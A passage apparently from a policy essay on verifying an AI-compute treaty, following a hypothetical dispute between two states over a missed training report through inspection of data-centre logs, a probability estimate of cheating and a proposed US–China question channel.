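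Deadlines also need consequences, or a cheat will ignore them. The agreement could treat a missed deadline as a breach of A's duty to cooperate. B should be slower to treat it as proof of a secret run, since Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it had no weapons left to hide.

The objection holds for the fastest training runs, because the procedure could not stop A from finishing a model in four days. The procedure could still establish what A had done and support demands about how A used the model afterwards.

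### States A and B in the commission

Suppose A and B have a binding treaty that includes this procedure but not the redraft's change notices or escape clause. A's new government has revoked the reporting order, and the quarterly report hasn't arrived.

On day 1, B privately asks where the report is and whether any company in A has carried out a large run. A replies on day 6 with a copy of the decree, which answers the first question but not the second, because the ministry no longer receives figures. On day 13, A persuades two data-centre companies to open their sealed logs and admits the neutral team to a third company's site, which has a 100-megawatt supply.

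The team reports on day 21. A sent no report, and the order ended when A said it did. One company trained a model in two rounds, of 7 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations. The first two companies' logs match their electricity bills, but the third company's logs are missing nine days. Its site could have performed at most about 2.3 × 10^25 operations in that time, which is too few for a complete large run but enough for part of one.

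The governments can now classify each matter separately. The missing report is a breach because A still owed it and had given no notice, but the team found no attempt to conceal the change. The governments have not settled what "run" means for the two rounds of training, or established the facts about the nine days. B withholds its next report until A sends the missing figures. Both governments agree to add rounds together until they settle a definition of "run", and A asks the third company for its backup records.

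The procedure also helps B judge whether A has cheated. The earlier calculation gave an 18 per cent chance of a violation after an interruption in an open, changeable state. Suppose an honest A could satisfy the neutral team nine times in ten, and a cheating A only three times in ten. A satisfactory result would lower the chance of a violation to about 7 per cent, and an unsatisfactory one would raise it to about 61 per cent. But if A had trained its model at a secret site, it might satisfy the team as easily as an honest state would.

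The United States and China have no commission like this for AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that their rivalry leaves any talks on AI safety vulnerable to doubts about intent, access and verification. The two governments could still adopt the first two steps for their incident channel without admitting inspectors. Each would name an office to receive private questions, and promise to acknowledge them within two days and answer within seven. An evasive answer would prove little, but if one government repeatedly missed the deadline, the other could cite the specific dates at their next meeting.
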